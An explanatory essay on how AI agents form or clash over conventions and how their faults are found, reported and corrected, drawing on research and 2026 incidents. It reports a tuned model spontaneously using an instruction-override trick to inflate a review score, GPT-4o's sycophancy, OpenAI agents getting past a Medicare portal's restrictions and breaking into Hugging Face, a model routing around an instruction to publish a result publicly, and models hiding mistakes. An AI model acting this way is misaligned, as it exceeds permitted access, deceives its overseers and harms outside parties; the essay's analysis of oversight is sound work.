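### Copying people

Language models pick up many human conventions from the human text they are trained on, without anyone programming them in. Agents from different developers will often have the same expectations if they were trained on similar text. They can differ where people follow different conventions. For example, a booking agent that learned mainly from American text may read 4/5 as 5 April, while one tuned for British clinics reads it as 4 May.

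Hammond and colleagues tested how two AI drivers trained on conflicting traffic rules would respond to an ambulance. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on American rules and another on Indian rules. The first learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle and the second to the left. In each simulated scene, an ambulance came up behind the two cars on a two-lane road. Another model, GPT-4 Vision, described the scene in words, and each driver model then chose an action, such as moving to the right lane or keeping its speed. The researchers counted a failure whenever the cars' conflicting moves blocked the ambulance.

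The tuned models failed in 31 of 40 scenes, while untuned copies of GPT-3.5 failed in 2 of 40. With so few scenes, the true failure rates could plausibly be from 62 to 88 per cent for the tuned pair and from 1 to 17 per cent for the untuned pair, but the gap is too wide to be explained by chance.

The experiment shows that two drivers can block an ambulance even though each follows a rule that works in its own country. It doesn't measure how often this would happen on a real road, because the researchers put the conflicting rules in deliberately. A company selling cars in both countries would presumably switch the rule at the border. Hammond and colleagues also call the experiment simple and note that it omits complex sensors and continuous steering. The experiment used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, and a newer model might notice the other car's move and adapt.

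The low failure rate of the untuned pair is also less reassuring than it looks, because both drivers were the same model and probably started with the same habits. A test with untuned models from two different developers would have been closer to the situation people worry about.

### Practising with copies

Developers can also let agents work out conventions themselves. In self-play, copies of a program play the same game together many times, and a training algorithm strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) tried this with a simple traffic game. Ten agents moved around a grid, and each could see only nearby agents and the direction of its goal. An agent gained 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 5 for hitting another agent.

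Lerer and Peysakhovich repeated the training from scratch 20 times. In some runs the agents learned to keep left and in others to keep right. Each group did well on its own, but an agent scored worse when it was moved into a group with the opposite habit.

The remedy was to show the agent a little of the other group's behaviour during training. Besides the usual rewards, the agent was rewarded for choosing what members of that group had done in the same situations. Twenty observations, two for each of the ten agents, were enough to steer it to the group's side of the road. Self-play had already taught it to reach a goal without crashing, so the observations had to settle only whether it drove on the left or the right. An agent that only copied the same observations, without any self-play, drove badly because it had to learn everything about driving from them.

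The more possible conventions there are, the harder it is to match a partner's by luck. In a second game, a speaker agent saw which of three landmarks was the goal and sent one of 20 symbols to a listener agent, which had to go there. Any three different symbols could stand for the landmarks, so there were 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible codes. Agents from separately trained pairs could not understand each other. Observations of the partner solved this problem too.

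In a third game, an agent could collect a plant alone for 1 point, or two agents could step on a stag together for 5 points each. Self-play never led to stag hunting, because early in training a partner hardly ever turned up. As in Lewis's game with a penalty of 26, the risk of a mismatch kept both players at the worse option. After watching agents that hunted stags, the newcomer often learned to join them, but Lerer and Peysakhovich had to change the payoffs to train those agents to hunt. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) explains that observations widen the set of starting points from which training ends at the group's convention.

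The method assumes that the group already has a stable convention to observe, as drivers in any country do. Two booking agents that different companies release in the same month may have none, and each company would then be training its agent to fit a partner that is still changing.

Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, looked for several road rules at once. Their simulated cars earned a point for arriving and lost one for crashing, with small penalties for slow progress and jerky driving. No reward or penalty depended on lanes or traffic lights. Both cars in a collision lost the same amount regardless of fault, so the training didn't require anyone to record a cause, as police officers had to after real crashes.

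The rules appeared mostly when driving was difficult. A car alone at a junction had no reason to obey the signals, and cars with perfect sensors drove aggressively. When Pal and colleagues added more cars, or made the sensors lose a quarter or half of their readings, the cars kept to lanes more consistently and obeyed the signals more. With three quarters of the readings missing, the cars no longer learned properly. At a junction copied from a real one, cars left in the order they had arrived about 85 per cent of the time. They kept a safe distance 98.45 per cent of the time, compared with 99.56 per cent for human drivers in real recordings.

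These results lend some support to the idea that crashes can teach road rules, since the simulated cars learned from collisions that hurt nobody. But all the cars shared one network, and some of their rules were specific to that network. Each car received the state of a traffic light as one of three numbers, and the researchers had to watch the trained cars to work out which number had come to mean red. A second training run could have given the same number the opposite meaning, as New York's traffic tower did with green. On a one-way highway, the faster cars ended up on the right, whereas people in countries that drive on the right normally overtake on the left.

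### Groups of language models

Language-model agents can settle on a convention without further training, because they can take earlier encounters into account. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) studied this with a naming game, using groups of 24 agents that all ran on the same model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent had a record of its last five encounters but was not told that it belonged to a group.

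Groups of agents running on each of the four models tested came to agree on one letter, and the groups on three of the models did so within 15 rounds. Groups of as many as 200 agents also agreed.

Some letters won far more often than others, although they were interchangeable and each should have won about equally often. The favourites differed from model to model. The preference could arise even when a single agent had none. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, an agent running on Meta's Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time on its first turn, close to even, but 56.3 per cent of the time by its third. The agents were reacting unevenly to failure. An agent that had played M and then Q, and clashed both times, returned to M 85 per cent of the time, while one that had clashed on Q and then M returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time.

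So a developer could test a single agent, find no preference, and still release a thousand copies that drift towards one convention. Another company's copies might drift towards a different one. These experiments don't show what would happen when the two groups met, because Flint Ashery and colleagues left groups that mix different models to future work.

They also tested how firmly a group holds to its convention, by planting agents that always used the losing letter. A small calculation shows why a minority can win. Suppose that each ordinary agent, like the drivers in Young's model, plays whatever most of its last five partners played. Let c be the share of planted agents and x the share of all plays that use their letter. Then x settles where

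x = c + (1 − c) f(x)

and f(x) is the chance that at least three of five partners played the new letter. With c at 10 per cent, x stays at about 11 per cent and the old letter survives. Once c passes about 16.5 per cent, the equation has no solution short of x = 1. Every convert makes the next conversion more likely, and the whole group switches.

In the human experiments that Flint Ashery and colleagues cite, a minority of about 25 per cent was enough to overturn a group's convention. The threshold for language models was sometimes far lower and sometimes far higher. With Llama 3, 2 per cent was enough in one case, which is a single agent in a group of 48. With Llama 2 it took 67 per cent, which is a majority. Groups running on Llama 3.1 sometimes abandoned the weaker letter without any planted agents. The Llama 3 agents remembered three encounters instead of five, so the conditions were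 not identical, but the results still suggest that the threshold depends heavily on the model and on which letter the group already uses. If one agent can overturn a group's convention, one attacker can too, a danger that Flint Ashery and colleagues warn about.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubted that the groups had formed conventions, because the models might have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. They also objected that agents in this game keep the last letter that matched, which makes agreement more likely.

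Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that every model they asked thought the game involved a single opponent, although nearly all the published work on it concerns large groups. When asked for the best strategy, the models recommended repeating whatever succeeded first. Following that advice rigidly would have prevented the group from agreeing, because different pairs would have settled on different letters. Planted agents also could not have changed the outcome if the models had been reciting it from memory.

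The reply deals well with the idea of a memorised ending, but less well with the simpler possibility that copies of one model agree quickly because they share preferences. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the game with 12 downloadable models, again in groups of 24. At first every agent had the names in the same order, and ten of the models formed conventions. Bin Tareaf then retested eight models with the list shuffled separately for each agent. Seven still agreed in every run but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long, and the eighth agreed in only two out of three runs. He concluded that the agents had relied mostly on a shared preference for certain names, and that they negotiated only when he disrupted it.

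Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled their lists from the start, so the order of the letters cannot explain their results. But shuffling would not remove a shared bias toward certain letters. Agents from two different companies would not necessarily share that bias, although different companies' models make some of the same errors, which suggests that they may share some biases too.

Seemingly trivial changes to the instructions also mattered. Agents running on Phi-3 formed a convention in 90 per cent of runs when a sentence described each agent's character, and in none when a table gave the same description. Agents running on a smaller version of Llama 3.1 than Flint Ashery and colleagues used never formed a convention until Bin Tareaf told them to be self-interested, and then they always did. Agents that two companies build on the same model could therefore coordinate very differently.

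Bin Tareaf's planted minorities had to be larger than the smallest ones in the earlier study to change a convention. Seven models switched convention with a minority of 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the model, and two others did not switch with any minority he tried, up to 40 per cent. He takes the human threshold to be 21 to 25 per cent. If he tested in steps of ten points, as the round figures suggest, the two models listed at 30 per cent could still have a threshold in the human range.

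Group size may also matter. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites work by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia in which language-model agents agreed on an arbitrary choice only in groups below a certain size, which depended on the model. Developers expect to release far more agents than 24 or 200.

### Talking to the partner

Hammond and colleagues expect better communication to ease many failures caused by mismatched habits, because two agents that can talk do not need to share habits. They make exceptions for split-second decisions and for cases where communication is burdensome, and the ambulance scenes may fall under these. A car at 30 miles an hour travels 88 feet during a two-second exchange of messages, whereas a patient's agent and a clinic's agent can easily spare two seconds.

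Both agents also have to realise that there is something to discuss, and Hammond and colleagues point out that this may not be obvious in an unfamiliar situation. The two booking agents that both retried after a lost connection each had a rule for such cases, but neither had any reason to mention it, just as an American driver has no reason to announce that he will keep right. People tend to notice a convention only after meeting someone who follows a different one.

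The agents must also connect words to actions in the same way, which researchers call grounding. Hammond and colleagues expect this to be harder when developers have given their agents different tools. For example, the clinic's agent might reply that Tuesday at ten is "held", which in the clinic's system reserves the slot for fifteen minutes. The patient's agent takes it to mean that the appointment is made, and the patient arrives to find that somebody else has the slot, even though both agents used correct English. The simulated cars of Pal and colleagues avoided this problem because they had learned together what the one-bit signal that each could pass to the car behind meant.

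Talking also gives a partner a way to cheat. Hammond and colleagues tuned a small Llama 2 model on 120 texts that mentioned manipulating language models by telling them to ignore their earlier instructions. They asked it to write film reviews that another model would score from 0 to 10. About 4 per cent of the time it used this trick and got a score of 1,000, though nobody had asked it to cheat. When they told it that a human would score the reviews, it never used the trick.

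Sensible developers will make agents wary of instructions in strangers' messages to protect them from manipulation. But this may also make it harder for other agents to reach agreement with them, because a message such as "you wait, I will try again" is also an instruction from a stranger, unless the developer has decided in advance which requests from a partner the agent should accept.

### Following a written protocol

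Developers can write conventions down in advance, as Hoover's committees did for drivers. Hammond and colleagues think agents in safety-critical work may need protocols, or fixed rules for communication, which people or the agents themselves could devise. Developers already use two general-purpose protocols.

In November 2024, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to outside tools and data, such as a clinic's calendar. The clinic runs a program called a server, which supplies a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a format for the information it needs. The model picks a tool, and the server returns the result in a standard form. Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 for communication between agents. An agent's operator publishes a "card" that lists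 what the agent can do and how to reach it. Another agent can then send it a task, and both use the same labels for the task's progress, such as working, waiting for input, completed or failed.

Compared with the Uniform Vehicle Code that Hoover's conference approved in 1926, the two protocols cover some areas extensively and others hardly at all.

| Matter | Uniform Vehicle Code | MCP and A2A |
|---|---|---|
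| Identity | Registration of cars and licences for drivers | Agent cards and ways to log in |
| Signals | Hand signals and the colours of lights on cars | Message formats and labels for a task's progress |
| Conduct towards others | Keeping right, meeting, overtaking and turning | Mostly left to developers |
| Restraint | Speed, drink-driving and penalties | Advice on asking for the user's consent |
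| Reports of harm | Serious accidents within 24 hours | No general duty |

The protocols help most with signals. They provide a common format so that two developers don't have to invent one, much as standard traffic lights mean a visitor doesn't have to learn a private code. But two booking agents could follow both protocols exactly and still book the same patient twice, because neither protocol specifies which agent should try again.

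The Model Context Protocol (MCP) partly addresses the problem of duplicate requests. A server can mark a tool as safe to repeat, meaning a second identical request changes nothing. If a clinic's booking tool works this way, a duplicate request does not create a second appointment. But the mark is optional, and under the specification, developers should not rely on marks from servers they do not trust.

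Many other expectations about conduct are also unsettled. Two agents may differ on how long an offer stands, whether silence means refusal, or who gives way when both want the last appointment of the day. For most of these questions, several answers would work if both agents used the same one, so they call for conventions in Lewis's sense. Developers could write these conventions into a later version of a protocol, or each trade could write its own.

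Asking users for consent is a different kind of rule, a restraint like a speed limit. MCP's specification recommends that applications get the user's agreement before a model uses a tool, but states that the protocol cannot enforce this. An application that doesn't ask is faster and less annoying, whatever other applications do, so writing the rule down does not give developers a reason to follow it.

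Protocols are much easier to change than road rules because two agents can adopt a new rule between themselves while everyone else keeps the old one. When two programs connect over MCP, each states which version it supports, so they can use one that both know. A driver cannot agree on a side of the road with each oncoming car, so Sweden had to move 2 million vehicles to the other side on one morning.

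Adopting a protocol is voluntary, as adopting the Uniform Vehicle Code was for the states that rewrote it to suit themselves, and a developer may support only part of a protocol. Agents that follow the same protocol may also behave differently. Because MCP describes its tools in ordinary language, an agent's choice depends partly on how its model interprets the description. In another of Bin Tareaf's games, two players choose whether to cooperate. When he swapped the order in which the instructions listed the two choices, without changing any other wording or the payoffs, one model's rate of cooperation fell by 58 percentage points.

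## How AI agents are corrected after deployment

Two booking agents can give one patient two appointments even if they share a protocol. Correcting that mistake requires the same steps as after a crash, from somebody noticing the harm to the correction reaching everyone concerned. A software fix is much faster to distribute than a new traffic rule, but the earlier steps often work worse for agents than they did for drivers.

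### From a harm to a changed program

Drivers usually know at once that they have collided, but a double booking is easy to overlook. The clinic's receptionist may see the same name twice, assume that the patient pressed a button twice, and delete one entry. The calendar doesn't show that two programs worked from different assumptions about which one should try again.

Outsiders do notice some harms. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court cases in which someone relied on citations that an AI system had invented. In the first half of 2026, the list was growing by five or six cases a day. Judges and opposing lawyers look up citations as part of their work, but hardly anyone checks a clinic's calendar for mistakes made by AI agents.

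Developers can also search their own records. OpenAI has used AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood had worsened, and to judge whether the chatbot had caused it. Such conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain breaches of the company's rules for its models. But if one conversation in ten went this way, those conversations would contain only about 18 per cent of all breaches. A search confined to them would therefore miss most breaches, as well as harms that users enjoy, which may not worsen their mood.

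A patient who wants to report the double booking has to choose between two companies, and probably doesn't know which agent was at fault. After a crash, by contrast, a police officer can fill in one form about both cars. Software companies have long accepted reports of security flaws, but OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy*, which covers the public numbering of such flaws, excludes the behaviour of its models. People can report that behaviour through other channels.

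Investigators of an agent's mistake may have better evidence than the police had in the 1920s, because a developer can record every message its agent sent and every tool it used. But each developer has only its own agent's record. The records show that the patient's agent and the clinic's agent each followed its rule, so each company could reasonably conclude that its own program had worked. Someone has to read both records to see that the rules clash, and neither of the main agent protocols requires the companies to share their records.

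A developer that finds a fault can change every copy running on its own computers within hours or days, but it can't change other companies' agents or copies of a model that people have downloaded and run themselves.

### Three cases

In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI corrected the fault within days.

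OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model release that the company reversed about five days after it began. The release started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

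Part of the cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. The company had first tried the update on a small group of users, as a fleet owner might test a repair on 30 cars, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but no formal test measured sycophancy, and managers relied on the measured results. OpenAI later added such a test and promised that behaviour problems could block a launch.

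This correction was unusually easy because OpenAI ran every copy and could restore the old version, and because millions of people could see the fault in their own conversations.

On 19 June 2026, Australian time (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got past the restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. The agent ran on an internal model without the usual safeguards, and nobody outside OpenAI saw the incident happen. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

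| Step | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to an email to the agency | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to somebody reading it | 10 to 11 September | 1.5 |
| From the reading to taking the portal offline | 11 to 15 September | 4 |

OpenAI may have found the access a little before 12 August, because the documents show only that it had a record by then. Either way, 83 of the 88 days passed before the agency received any warning.

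OpenAI discovered the access when it went back over billions of agent runs. It later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The searches were costing it more than $500,000 a day. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that the company had waited to warn people because it wanted more of the facts, and had since learned to do so even with partial information. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. The owner of a parked car will find the dent even if the driver who hit it leaves no note, but the agency noticed nothing for almost three months. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony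 Albanese, wanted investigators to find out why.

OpenAI's email to the agency went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day and that also received hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after it arrived. Before then, the agency's security chief had planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything unless both sides agreed. Victims can have their own reasons to keep an incident quiet, as did drivers in the 1920s who feared lawsuits.

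The agency could fix the weakness in its portal, but only OpenAI could correct the agent. Fixing the portal protects that one website from human intruders and every company's agents. Other websites also benefit if OpenAI corrects its agent, though they still need protection from human intruders and other companies' agents.

By the time of the email, OpenAI had dealt with a more serious incident. In July 2026, during a security test, a large group of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. In August the company announced that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. According to a statement quoted in the newsletter thezvi, it also began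 to require "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training".

The pause applied only to OpenAI. But Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported similar incidents in 2026, months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

### Whether lessons outlast a version

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the top model on its capability index held that place for a median of about seven weeks between February 2024 and June 2026. Developers also change models without renaming them. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, or about one every ten weeks. Developers withdraw some models within months. The Australian agency waited twelve weeks for its warning, longer than a leading model typically stays at the top of the index.

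An agent's common faults will show up in the seven weeks before the next version arrives, but rare ones may not. If an agent has made n independent bookings without a mistake, its developer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. At 1,000 bookings a day, the developer needs 30 days without a mistake to claim a rate below one in 10,000. Claiming a rate below one in 100,000 takes 300 days, about six times as long as a typical leader stays in the lead.

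The agent's partners change as well. If it deals with agents from ten other companies, and each company replaces its agent every seven weeks on its own schedule, one of the ten is replaced about every five days on average. Real companies may update less often, but a habit that two agents have settled into may still not last long after either company retrains its model.

A recent case at OpenAI gives some evidence that behaviour does not always carry over from one version of a model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which the company gave to some of its staff in the first half of 2026. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but the new one often kept trying. Once, when told to post a result only on an internal channel, it spent an hour finding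 a way to publish it on a public website because the public project's instructions called for that. The company's existing tests had not captured such behaviour. The earlier models' record of stopping at restrictions was no evidence that this one would stop.

Some of what OpenAI learned will probably apply to later models. It suspended access and turned the failures into new tests, and found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the new model to remember them. It then restored limited access with a monitor that tracks the whole task and can pause it. When staff replayed some of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, though not all of it.

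OpenAI reported no serious evasion in the several weeks after it restored access, but that is a short period, and the company was judging its own product. In its earlier statement *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI called insights from previous models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Developers can run a test built from a failure on every later version, but a clean record, like a robotaxi's safe miles, counts only for the version that produced it.

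OpenAI quickly withdrew the result that the model published, but other people in the same public contest had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it. One of those entries came from an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The result was a harmless improvement in training a small language model, but an agent could pick up a bad habit from another company's agent in the same way. Its own developer would then have no reason to hear about the other company's fix.

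### Reporting duties and incident lists

By late 2026 some AI developers had to report serious incidents, much as drivers must under the Uniform Vehicle Code. In Europe, this duty applies to companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety chapter has applied since August 2025. The time limits for reporting start when the company becomes aware of the incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, and OpenAI has signed the whole code. California's law on frontier AI (the most advanced models) took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027.

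| Scheme | Time limit | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm | EU officials |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency office |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | State officials |
| OpenAI's own framework | 6 or 12 business days, none for complex cases | The public |

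OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* accordingly includes a procedure for critical safety incidents, from detection to reporting outside the company.

Legislators wrote these reporting duties with disasters in mind. California's definition of a reportable incident mainly covers death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe, so even a thousand double bookings would not qualify. The five-day European limit may not have covered the Medicare portal incident, because the agent ran on an internal model. If it had, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August at the latest, but a report to EU officials would not by itself have warned the Australian agency. The EU's AI Act also requires makers of high-risk systems to report incidents, but in July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Australian government is considering mandatory reports of AI-related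 cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

On 16 September 2026, six days after its email to Australia, OpenAI published a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case in which a model departed from its intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Investigators then put the case on one of three tracks, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI publishes reports on simple cases within six business days and on those needing a minor investigation within twelve, but complex cases have no fixed date. The Hugging Face attack would have been on the slowest track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Cases that affect outsiders also go on this track, so those who most need a quick report may wait longest for a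 full one, although OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as it can.

An incident can also go unreported because of how it is categorised. In September 2026 outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI already knew about the posts. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports OpenAI's explanation that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Similarly, a traffic official who left out every collision at a junction because last year's report had described one would never learn that the junction was getting worse.

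OpenAI has warned readers not to take its first six reports as evidence of how often its models misbehave. To show that, the reports would need a measure of exposure, like miles driven for cars. The nearest figures are the billions of runs the company reviewed and the 100 or more organisations it notified. If it reviewed two billion runs, it notified about one organisation per 20 million runs. But many of those runs may have had no internet access, and a run can last a minute or a week. A better unit would be the hours in which an agent could act on someone else's system. No developer is obliged to publish that figure.

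The AI Incident Database, an independent public collection built largely from news reports, held 1,361 incidents by mid-2026. Journalists write about what is new or shocking, so the database is a good source of examples but a poor guide to how often incidents happen. The same is true of newspaper stories about road crashes.

Failures between agents are the hardest to find in any of these records, but OpenAI's first reports include one. In April 2026, a group of its agents had to complete a workbook together using only local files. They had trouble passing files to one another, so one agent uploaded the files to the public internet and sent the others a link. OpenAI could explain the failure because it ran all the agents and had all their messages. If the agents had come from four companies, each company would have had only part of this information, and current rules require each developer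 to report only on its own model. A common report form for agents, like the crash report that the 1924 conference drew up, would need to include at least the version of each agent involved and the protocol between them.

### Whether developers can learn safely by releasing

The most optimistic view is that AI will spread slowly enough for people to learn as it does. *AI as Normal Technology*, written by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes inventing AI methods from building products and adopting them. It argues that adoption in safety-critical work lags decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators are cautious. On this view, a few clinics will try booking agents first, and their mistakes will warn the rest. According to a course page at Aalborg University, Denmark can mostly adapt its existing rules if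 Narayanan and Kapoor are right, and otherwise may need new institutions.

The Medicare case is a better objection to the essay than the one in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply. The reply suspects that the essay is popular because people would like it to be true, which doesn't show that it is false. In the Medicare case, nobody at the Australian agency had adopted an AI agent. A clinic that waits ten years to buy an agent can still be visited by other people's agents. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience is a reasonable answer. The agent got in through a weakness that a human intruder could also have used, so closing it helps against both, and the agency rated the impact as low. But resilience is a separate defence from slow adoption, and only resilience could protect the portal.

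OpenAI defends a policy it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing each system in stages and learning from its use before building the next. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to adapt and to put regulation in place. The company was more cautious with GPT-2, an early language model, which it at first withheld because it expected a sudden jump in ability and thought that each system deserved more caution than its apparent power required. It now expects steady progress, with the current system as the best guide to the next.

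Miles Brundage, who used to head OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting this history. According to Fortune (2025), he objected that the new account favours release unless there is overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI's cases partly support both sides. The flattery in GPT-4o became apparent only after the full release, because the small trial had not revealed it. With the long-running model, however, the company learned what it needed from limited use by its own staff. That supports learning from experience but does not justify releasing a model to everyone.

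The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the most dangerous failures are those that this kind of learning misses. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he argues that humanity probably survives if people can see the problems with AI and fix them one by one, so anyone who wants to improve the odds should work on the cases where that process breaks down. His conclusion also assumes that people can make progress on those cases without the feedback they use to fix other problems.

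Correction can fail when training hides a problem. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers remove the messages, so the software fails silently and customers are no better off. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it towards higher ratings, has the same effect because it rewards answers whose faults the raters overlook. The GPT-4o update fits this account well, since users' ratings helped to cause the model's flattery and their approval helped to conceal it. Staff still recognised the fault within two days of the full release, but a milder tendency to flatter might have lasted much longer.

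People may also fail to ask the right question. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone has an AI design a cheap fusion generator for the home. It works as promised, but nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb until the plans are everywhere. His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but slowly poisoned the people who breathed the exhaust. Only a large test lasting decades would have revealed the poisoning, which was one of the worst harms of motoring and would not have appeared in crash reports.

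*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) answers him on a narrower question, whether a careful team could start with an AI that mostly accepts human correction and improve it step by step until it reliably does. Its author identifies three dangers and guesses that, taken separately, they have a 25, 50 and 70 per cent chance of ruining the attempt. If the dangers are independent, the chance of escaping all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 per cent. But a team that failed to notice a sudden jump in ability would probably also be worse at noticing deception, so the failures would tend to occur together and the chance of avoiding all of them would be somewhat higher. The author concludes that the attempt is unlikely to work but not certain to fail.

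They disagree about what an AI's behaviour can show. The reply compares the AI to a student who passes harder and harder algebra tests, until it becomes unreasonable to doubt that the student knows algebra. Wentworth responds in the comments that training rewards only an AI's output, so an AI that searches its own reasoning for bad plans gets the same reward as one that merely writes as if it did. He thinks people who rely on such indirect measures usually turn out to be measuring something else. He allows that some fields make progress because enough of their customers can recognise a bad product.

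That exception covers many of the failures that matter for conventions between agents. A clinic can recognise a double booking, and two companies whose agents keep clashing both lose, so neither agent gains by hiding the problem. Wentworth's argument applies much more to agents that hide their mistakes, as some models in OpenAI's first six reports did.

The history of steamboats shows how much harm can occur when lawmakers wait for visible disasters before fixing the rules. In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat Moselle exploded at Cincinnati, and about 150 people died or went missing. Congress passed a safety law that year that required inspectors to check that boilers were safe but didn't define "safe". In 1852, 33 days after at least 70 people died in the wreck of the Henry Clay, Congress listed the permitted boiler materials and required pressure tests, but local officials still enforced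 the law unevenly. In 1865 the Sultana, which was badly overloaded and had a poorly repaired boiler, exploded and killed more than 1,700 people. Congress did not create a national inspection service until 1871, 33 years after the Moselle explosion.

Congress handled food somewhat differently in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* exposed the filth in Chicago's meatpacking plants. One law put federal inspectors in the plants, who could stop tainted meat before anyone ate it. Another, on food and drugs, let officials act only once a product was on sale, and they had to prove it was harmful. The AI reporting duties of 2026 are closer to the food and drug law, since an incident triggers them.

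Making rules before there is much experience also has risks. In 1865 the British Parliament required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag, and limited the vehicle's speed to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Legislators were thinking of steam engines that weighed 12 to 14 tons, but by the time the flag rule ended in 1896, it also applied to cars of about one ton. The American steamboat service of 1871 faced less of this risk because Congress had given it the power to write safety rules, which it could revise without waiting for a new act of Congress or another explosion.
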